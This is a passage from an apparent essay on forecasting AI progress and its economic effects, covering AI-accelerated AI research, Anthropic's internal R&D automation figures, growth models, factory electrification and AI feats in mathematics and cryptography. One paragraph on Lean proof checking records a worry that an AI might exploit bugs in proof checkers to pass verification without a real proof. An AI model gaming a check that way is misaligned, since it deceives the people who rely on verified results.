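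Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI handles their own research. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. OpenAI's figure was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes, and Google's was about 9 minutes.

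Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. If more than a fifth of a company's requests are impossible or too vague, no system can succeed at 80% of them. That problem affects the 80% horizon far more than the average success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. The agents did well at checking on the training of new models, but failed about three-quarters of the complex programming tasks involved in running them. METR's trend is therefore a poor guide to when AI will do most research work, even if it correctly predicts results on METR's own tasks.

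### When AI speeds up AI research

AI has also begun to do AI research, so better AI could bring the next improvement sooner. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

A simple model shows why. Let *r* be the number of times that capability doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does the research, and that the effort it supplies each month is proportional to its capability. For capability to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but AI that is twice as capable supplies the effort twice as fast. The time for each doubling is

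2^(1/*r* − 1)

times the time for the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1 they get longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64 years | 171 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 6 years |
| 1.5 | 6 weeks | 4 years |

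Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable on whatever scale the forecaster is using. A fairly small increase in *r*, from 0.8 to 1.2, brings the tenth doubling forward by almost twenty years. Yet the difference would be hard to notice at first, because the second doubling would take a little over 14 months at 0.8 and a little under 11 months at 1.2.

The model cannot hold indefinitely when *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about nine years, so something must slow the process before then. Even an "intelligence explosion" would have to be the steep part of an S-curve, and the model does not show where the curve would flatten.

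No public measurement settles whether *r* is above or below 1. To estimate it, researchers need records of capability and total effort, and the most useful ones belong to the companies. Researchers also have to decide how to add up human work, AI work and the computing power used in experiments.

### How much research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research and development AI performs. Anthropic reports that its model Claude led about 26% of this work at the company in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Work counts as led by Claude if Claude does most of it from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself, but at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

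IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the extent to which AI had automated its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. These ratings may be biased because the company used its own AI to assess how much that AI does.

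*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Benjamin Todd extends Anthropic's figures and forecasts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This forecast faces the same difficulty as Modis's. If the February figure is treated as 1%, a logistic curve through only the February and August figures reaches 92% by February 2027 with a ceiling of 100%. With a ceiling of 50%, a curve through the same two points reaches 49%. The lower curve would be closer to the truth if Claude cannot yet lead the half of the work that needs the most judgement.

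The share of work that AI leads also does not show how much faster research has become. METR tried to measure the speed-up directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using staff interviews and internal data that outsiders do not normally see. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its broader estimate was that the pace had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

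METR thought that AI had probably caused most of this acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The few remaining data points fit more than one trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. The points also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump caused by a larger model might not happen again, whereas a lasting change in the growth rate would affect a long-range forecast much more.

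Even a real doubling of the pace would not show that *r* is above 1. When AI first starts contributing to research, total effort rises and progress speeds up whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is below 1, progress will later slow again as ideas become harder to find. One year of faster progress is too short to show whether *r* is above or below 1.

### Computing power as a limit

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI can produce ideas more easily than it can produce computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses this constraint to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Companies make progress both by finding better methods and by training models with more computing power, so methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing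 power matter equally in finding new methods, as Cotra assumes, doubling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

She raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers have already found many of the easier improvements. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Both figures are rough, but on this reasoning AI has made the researchers' own work much faster while only doubling the pace of progress.

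The same assumption slows progress in the feedback model. If computing power stays fixed and counts for half, AI that is twice as capable supplies only √2 times as much effective effort. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above 2. With *r* at 1.2, ten doublings would take about 35 years instead of 6.

Computing power will not stay fixed, because companies are still buying more of it. Labour and computing power may also not matter equally. Better researchers might learn the same amount from smaller experiments, which would make computing power less of a limit. But some ideas may work only at full scale, and even the best researchers would need large experiments to test them.

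AI companies' own statements don't settle whether bottlenecks will slow AI progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that AI agents are speeding up the company's research, but that overall progress will probably lag behind measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI improves itself without human help and only computing power limits the pace, according to the news site The Decoder. METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

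### Do these disputes rest on facts?

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree much more about history and how technology changes than about AI itself. They say each side has to assume answers to questions that science cannot settle: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological growth will accelerate, continue steadily or stall. They conclude that governments should not consult only technical experts about AI's long-term future.

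If Fisher and Severini are right, people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about 2050. Kurzweil and Modis nearly do, since Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book. Fisher and Severini say that the two men disagree about the choice of model "rather than historical priors", which seems to count against their thesis. But when two curves fit the data equally well, people have to choose between them on other grounds, and their view of history is an obvious candidate.

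Their thesis fits the disputes of 2026 less well. Naam and the people who extrapolate METR's trend disagree about how much real work AI can do now and how quickly that is changing. Better records could largely settle that disagreement. Evidence has also changed people's minds. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reports that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress. Experts and superforecasters came closer to agreeing on AI's importance after seeing nine months of new systems.

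Views of history therefore seem to matter most for forecasts several decades ahead, where measurements give little basis for choosing a curve. Some disagreements that look philosophical may reflect missing data. How quickly ideas become harder to find and how far computing power limits research are questions of fact, but outsiders have to guess at the answers, partly because AI companies keep most of the relevant records private.

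## Why do people who agree about AI's abilities disagree about its effects?

Two economists can give the same odds that AI will surpass people at most kinds of work by 2030 and still expect very different economies in 2050. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the disagreement about growth comes from different views of AI's effects rather than its abilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

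### What economists expect from very capable AI

Everyone in the survey considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030, similar to the LEAP panel's. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

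The table gives each group's median forecast of annual American economic growth, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

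The typical economist thinks that AI better than people at most tasks would raise annual growth by about one percentage point, to 3.5%. By 2050 that would make the economy 25% larger than in their overall forecast, which is roughly how much the American economy has grown since 2016. Growth would still be slower than the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

In explaining their forecasts, the economists cited an ageing population, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips and, most often, the time people take to adopt new technology. Even in the scenario of rapid AI progress, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. The survey form displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept the forecasts too close to those rates.

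### Dividing up the disagreement

Suppose you pick a growth rate for 2045–49 from the economists' answers by choosing a scenario at random, according to the odds they gave, then an economist, and then a figure from the range that economist considers plausible in that scenario. Repeating this many times gives a spread of figures. Karger and colleagues measured the spread by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and divided that variance into four parts.

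| Source of the spread | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from uncertainty that each economist admits to. They disagree with each other almost entirely about how much growth a given level of AI would bring. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite of Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

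But the result depends heavily on who took part. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, that 13-point gap changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress took growth to 30%, as some models allow, the same gap would change the forecast by more than 3.5 points. Disagreement about AI's abilities matters little in this sample partly because most of these economists think those abilities have a modest effect on growth. Cunningham could still be right about the dispute between these economists and people who expect explosive growth.

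The scenarios also stop in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI in 2045, and the calculation counts this as disagreement about economics. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Karger and colleagues recognise that participants may have pictured different abilities within one scenario, but they doubt that this explains much of the disagreement, because participants' written reasons described broadly similar AI.

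Those reasons relied a great deal on history, much as Fisher and Severini would expect, and electricity was one of the main examples.

### Forty years for the electric factory

New York and London had electric generating stations by 1881. Yet a careful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient, according to History News Network's account of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. David thought the delay could help economists understand why computers were taking so long to raise productivity.

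The gains from electricity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. Economists measure such gains with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

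In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts across several floors. When owners first bought electric motors, they often used each one to turn a shaft for a group of machines and left the rest of the factory as it was. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. The buildings no longer had to support overhead shafts, so they could have a single storey and lighter walls. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the others.

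All this usually required a new building. David, quoted in *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, explained the delay by saying that it did not pay to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam and water power. Damron reports in *Gains from factory electrification* that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930. Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. David and Wright also cite the end of mass immigration from Europe, after which industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices and employers became more selective about whom they hired.

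Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, explain the delay more simply, by arguing that electricity was not yet worth buying in most places. They compared industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, both near early hydroelectric stations and farther away. Within 70 kilometres of a station, productivity was already growing faster in the power-intensive industries by 1900, and by 1920 it had grown about 10% more than in the others. Factories there also changed their equipment and workforce within about ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared the industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long delay.

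The two explanations imply different delays for AI. If factories were slow to benefit from electricity mainly because cheap power had not reached them, AI should have its effects much sooner, since it reaches any office with an internet connection and its price is falling fast. If they were slow because they had to replace their buildings, the delay depends on how much of a hospital or a bank has to change before AI is useful there. Evidence from Fiszbein and colleagues shows that firms could reorganise faster than is usually thought, but it comes from manufacturers, who could mostly rearrange their premises without asking anyone else.

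### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will follow the older pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so they do not use "normal" to mean minor.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers develop a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so faster progress on models does not necessarily speed up the rest. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks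 of the delay are obvious.

This argument does not require AI's abilities to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported in November 2026 is therefore not evidence against it. But the argument does require AI to spread slowly, and people disagree even about how fast it is spreading now.

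ChatGPT gained 100 million users in its first two months, which is often cited as proof of unusually fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of those users were only curious, and that two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. Nearly a year after it first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

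These figures are old for such a fast-moving subject, but the distinction between having access to a tool and changing how one works is still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that AI tends to speed up steps that were not holding the work back. They add that in law and some other competitive fields, a productivity gain may just intensify competition. For example, neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both can produce ten times as many documents.

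*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* identifies a possible difference. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to jobs that used their brains, but it is unclear where they would move if machines took over those jobs too.

AI might also do some of the adapting itself. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI sends engineers to help farmers and the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work. Much of that help is programming and explaining, which AI does increasingly well. AI could therefore shorten the stages in which companies build products and people learn to use them, but it would shorten the last stage less, because that stage depends on other people's consent.

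So part of the dispute is about which of the complements Rosenberg described AI could supply for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important obstacles lie outside AI systems, and that AI therefore could not remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

### Acemoglu's arithmetic

The most widely discussed low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, who first published it as a working paper in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from Hulten's theorem. This says that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size. If something makes up 1% of the economy and its cost falls by half, the economy as a whole gains about 0.5%. For AI, this gives

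gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving on them is 15.4%. The result is

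0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

or 0.71% over ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. After allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, he lowered the ten-year figure to 0.55%, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

The formula is hard to object to when the changes are small, but the answer depends on the inputs. The table keeps labour's share of costs at 57% and varies the other three inputs. The first row is Acemoglu's estimate, and the other rows are illustrations.

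| Tasks AI can affect | Share of those worth automating within ten years | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 23% | 50% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 2.9% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 7.1% | 0.7 |

Of the inputs, the cost saving has held up best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds productivity gains that are usually between 15 and 30% in experiments in real workplaces, and between 20 and 60% in controlled studies. But most of those studies tested assistants, and agents can now do much more of the work by themselves. The old figures for how many tasks AI can affect and how many are worth automating are much harder to defend. In a review cited by Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel made more generous assumptions about both and estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3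 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, about 20% over ten years. It replaces the 27% with an average productivity boost of 175%, which allows for future improvements in models. With Acemoglu's other inputs, however, 175% gives only 4.6%. The published figure matches what the formula gives without the 23%, as if companies would use AI for every task it can affect. The calculation also seems to treat the productivity boost as a cost saving, although a saving can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much in an hour needs 64% less labour for the same work. With a saving of 64% and every exposed task automated, the formula gives about 7%.

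Acemoglu has since changed his mind about some of this. According to a later version of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, he told an interviewer in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he had expected, but that companies were still slow to use them in production. He would presumably now raise the first column of the table by more than the second.

His estimate covers ten years and can't reliably be extended to 2050 by adding another 0.07 points for each extra year, because it measures a single round of savings from a particular set of tasks. That set could grow, or the savings could run out. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which *Contra Acemoglu on AI* regards as the most important way AI could affect the economy.

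### How growth could explode

Models of explosive growth start from the possibility that Acemoglu left out. In an ordinary economy, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because the number of workers is limited. If capital receives 40% of income, a standard model implies that doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by about a third. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, doubling the number of machines would double output.

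Suppose a dollar's worth of such machines produces 40 cents of output a year. If their owners reinvest half of this and 5 cents' worth of machinery wears out, the stock of machines grows by 15% a year. Output grows at the same rate and can keep doing so without new inventions.

Automating research adds a second loop. More machines do more research, which makes each machine more productive. If research doubles what a dollar of machinery produces, from 40 to 80 cents, growth rises from 15% to 35%. A larger economy can pay for more research, so the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek reviewed such models in 2023 and found that automating both production and research could end the fairly steady growth of the past two centuries. As with AI that speeds up its own development, the acceleration could not last forever.

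Tom Davidson's 2021 report discussed growth of around 30% a year, which would double an economy in less than three years. In 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. They accepted that regulation, physical limits or the difficulty of making AI do what people want could prevent it. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, no group's median forecast came close to 30% annual growth, even if AI progressed rapidly.

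### Tasks that stay scarce

The rapid scenario in that survey describes AI that surpasses people at most tasks, while the explosive models need it to do nearly all of them. The difference is very large if the tasks depend on one another. Suppose that all the work in an economy has to be done in fixed proportions, that AI does a share *s* of it at no cost, and that people move to the rest. Output can then rise to at most

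1 / (1 − *s*)

times its old level. Automating half of the work doubles output, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. Spread over twenty years, that is extra growth of about 3.5%, 12% or 26% a year. Afterwards growth depends on how quickly people get better at the remaining work, or on how soon AI can take that over as well.

Economists call a closely related pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. His classic example was a string quartet, which takes four players as long to perform as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' wages have to rise roughly in line with wages elsewhere, or people would stop becoming musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The parts of an economy that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending and come to determine how fast the whole economy grows.

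Suppose half of all spending goes on things AI can make, where productivity grows by 30% a year, and half on things that need people, where it grows by 1%. If customers always want the two in the same proportions, the economy grows by almost 14% in the first year. After ten years, the AI-made half has become so cheap that it accounts for only about 7% of spending, and growth is below 3%. Growth would slow less if customers were willing to replace the expensive things with cheap ones, as most people do when they listen to recorded music instead of paying for live performances.

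The same problem can arise in research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes Jones's 2025 argument that steps which are hard to improve will limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the formula above, for example, if the share of work that only people can do halves every five years, the ceiling on output doubles every five years, which allows growth of about 15% a year for as long as the halving continues.

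Much of the disagreement between economists and believers in explosive growth is therefore about how long the last tenth of the work will need people. Someone who thinks that care, persuasion, legal responsibility or physical experiments will need people for decades should expect growth closer to the economists' forecasts, even with extraordinary AI. The models show what follows from each assumption, but they provide no evidence about how long people will be needed.

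### The American economy in late 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. That month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour worked was 2.1% higher than a year before. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the averages since 1947 at about 3% for economic growth and 2% for productivity growth. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which their share was below half.

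Growth of 4.3% is faster than the economists expected even in the rapid scenario, but their forecast was a five-year average and this is one quarter. Part of the growth came from spending on AI infrastructure such as data centres, which adds to national output whether or not the AI ever makes anyone more productive. The productivity figure is a more direct measure of that benefit, and it is close to its long-run average.

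However, ordinary productivity growth is consistent with all the main views. An effect of 0.07 percentage points a year is far too small to see in national statistics. If AI resembles factory electrification, the gains should not have arrived yet. Models of explosive growth also don't predict much acceleration while people still do most of the work.

The fall in labour's share of income is more unusual. Machines replacing workers would produce such a fall, but so would exceptional profits at the companies selling chips and computing power. Fiszbein and colleagues found that labour's share also fell in the early years of factory electrification, even though electricity created more manufacturing jobs than it destroyed. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected one measure of it to fall by 2030 at every speed of AI progress, from 55.5% in 2025 to 55% with slow progress and 52%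 with rapid progress. The size of the fall over several years would therefore be more informative than its direction.

If productivity growth rose to 4 or 5% across most industries for several years, that would be strong evidence against the lowest estimates. It would not show that explosive growth was about to begin, because American manufacturing had a surge of that size in the 1920s and explosive growth did not follow.

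## How much could superhuman ability in only some domains change civilisation?

The models of explosive growth assume AI that can do nearly every kind of work. The AI of 2026 is better than any person at some kinds of work and worse than most people at others, so its effects depend partly on which kinds it does well.

Chess is an example of how little superhuman ability in one domain can change civilisation. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2006 a program on an ordinary computer had beaten a later champion. Players now train with these programs and tournament organisers search players for hidden phones, but very little has changed outside chess.

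### Three tests of a domain

Superhuman ability is likely to matter more in a field if many other activities use the field's results, if people can check those results easily, and if those who use them can keep up with the rate at which AI produces them. These criteria rank fields only roughly. Nobody has validated them, and hindsight may bias anyone who applies them to famous cases, since the outcomes of some are already known.

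The cost of checking matters because AI often produces many wrong answers along with the right ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 candidate answers are right. Each right answer then costs $200 to find if a check costs $10, and $200,000 if a check costs $10,000, even if the AI's own work is free.

| Domain | Do many other activities use the results? | Can people check them cheaply? | Can the next step keep up? |
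|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | No | Yes, by playing | There is hardly any next step |
| Protein structures | Yes, in biology and medicine | Only partly, without an experiment | No, laboratory work and drug trials are slow |
| Mathematics | Some of them | Yes, if the proof is in a formal language | Only partly, because people need time to understand it |
| Codebreaking | Yes, wherever people rely on encryption | Usually | Attackers can, defenders often can't |
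| Software | Yes, almost everywhere | Partly, with automatic tests | It depends on the organisation |

It is hardest to judge in advance whether other activities will use a field's results. For example, the lawyers at Bell Labs would have said that telephone companies had no use for the laser.

### Chess and Go

Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Go players learned new moves from it, but those moves don't help engineers or doctors in their work.

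The method behind AlphaGo did prove useful elsewhere. Deep Blue relied on chips built to search through chess positions, whereas AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that learned from examples and from playing against themselves. DeepMind later adapted this approach for a system that proved mathematical statements, and in 2024 that system helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The three tests would not have shown this, because they cover only what a system produces and not what its developers learn from building it.

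### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to need months or years of laboratory work to find a single shape. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted about two-thirds of the shapes in a blind test roughly as accurately as an experiment could. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, about a thousand times the number of shapes biologists had found by experiment. Two of AlphaFold 2's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

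Biologists use these predictions widely, but new medicines are not arriving much faster. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that progress in mathematics has had no equivalent in drug discovery or experimental biology. To check a prediction about what a protein does, researchers must make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford University, told Hall that machines can carry out only a limited range of real experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

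It is too early to conclude that AlphaFold will have little effect on medicine, because human trials and approval typically take about ten years. A drug that entered trials in 2022 would reach patients in about 2032.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on more than 370 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

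The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took much more human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released it on 20 November without a paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at a hundred pages a day.

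Mathematicians nevertheless knew within a day that the proof was correct. Alpöge had released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it. Dozens of people ran the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than a similar one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

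On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written in ordinary mathematical prose. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. AI can therefore make conventional proofs easier to check too, although a reader's failure to find a mistake in 940 pages is much weaker evidence than a successful check in Lean.

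Proofs are easy to check partly because people have worked hard to make checking reliable. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, of which there are now 36, and by building checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to.

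The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has changed very little outside mathematics so far. Within mathematics, it established the hundreds of results that mathematicians had already proved on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. He does not expect the proof itself to produce a new technology. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so people could rely on it before it was proved. But Yates compares the result to learning the structure of the atom before nuclear power existed, which is a fair warning against assuming that it will never have a use.

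How much superhuman ability in mathematics would help other sciences depends on how often a missing proof holds them back. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, expects quick benefits in physics, where getting the mathematics right is a large part of the work. Biologists and social scientists almost never have to wait for a proof. They need data, which can't provide the certainty of a proof checked in Lean.

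Even when a calculation is useful, someone may have to find the questions it can help answer. The physicist Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude to build BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations. Similar calculations occur in many sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Claude-shaped science* that many of these connections were correct but didn't interest specialists until he worked with them to find better questions. Bresnahan described the same difficulty with earlier inventions, whose makers did not know what people in other trades needed.

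The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, says mathematicians will also need years to extract the ideas from Alpöge's proof. AI systems may not have to wait, because they can use a theorem in Lean as a step in further proofs whether or not anyone understands it. Mathematics could then advance much faster than people's understanding of it.

### Cryptography

Codebreaking affects everyday life more directly than most mathematics does, because banks, governments and websites depend on encryption. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The model took 60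 hours to find the attack, at a cost of about $100,000, and the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). They could act quickly because nobody had deployed it. If banks and phone makers had adopted HAWK, they would have had to replace it in every affected system, which can take years.

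The same article describes two new records for breaking RSA, a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Since 2020, the largest public challenge number anyone had factored was 829 bits long. In September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Anyone can check such a result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors.

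The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and did not discover a new way of factoring. They used machines that would otherwise have been idle, so the records depended on a large supply of computing power as well as programming skill. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Most websites moved more than a decade ago to 2,048-bit keys, which take about four billion times as much work to break by the usual American security ratings, so the immediate danger is mainly to old equipment that still uses the shorter keys.

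Cryptography also shows that one side can act on a discovery much faster than the other. An attacker who learns how to break a key can start reading messages at once, while the defenders have to find and update every device that uses it. In some fields, superhuman ability may therefore cause harm sooner than it brings benefits. The people who found the weaknesses in the HAWK and RSA cases published them, but a government or criminal group might keep such a discovery secret.

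### Software

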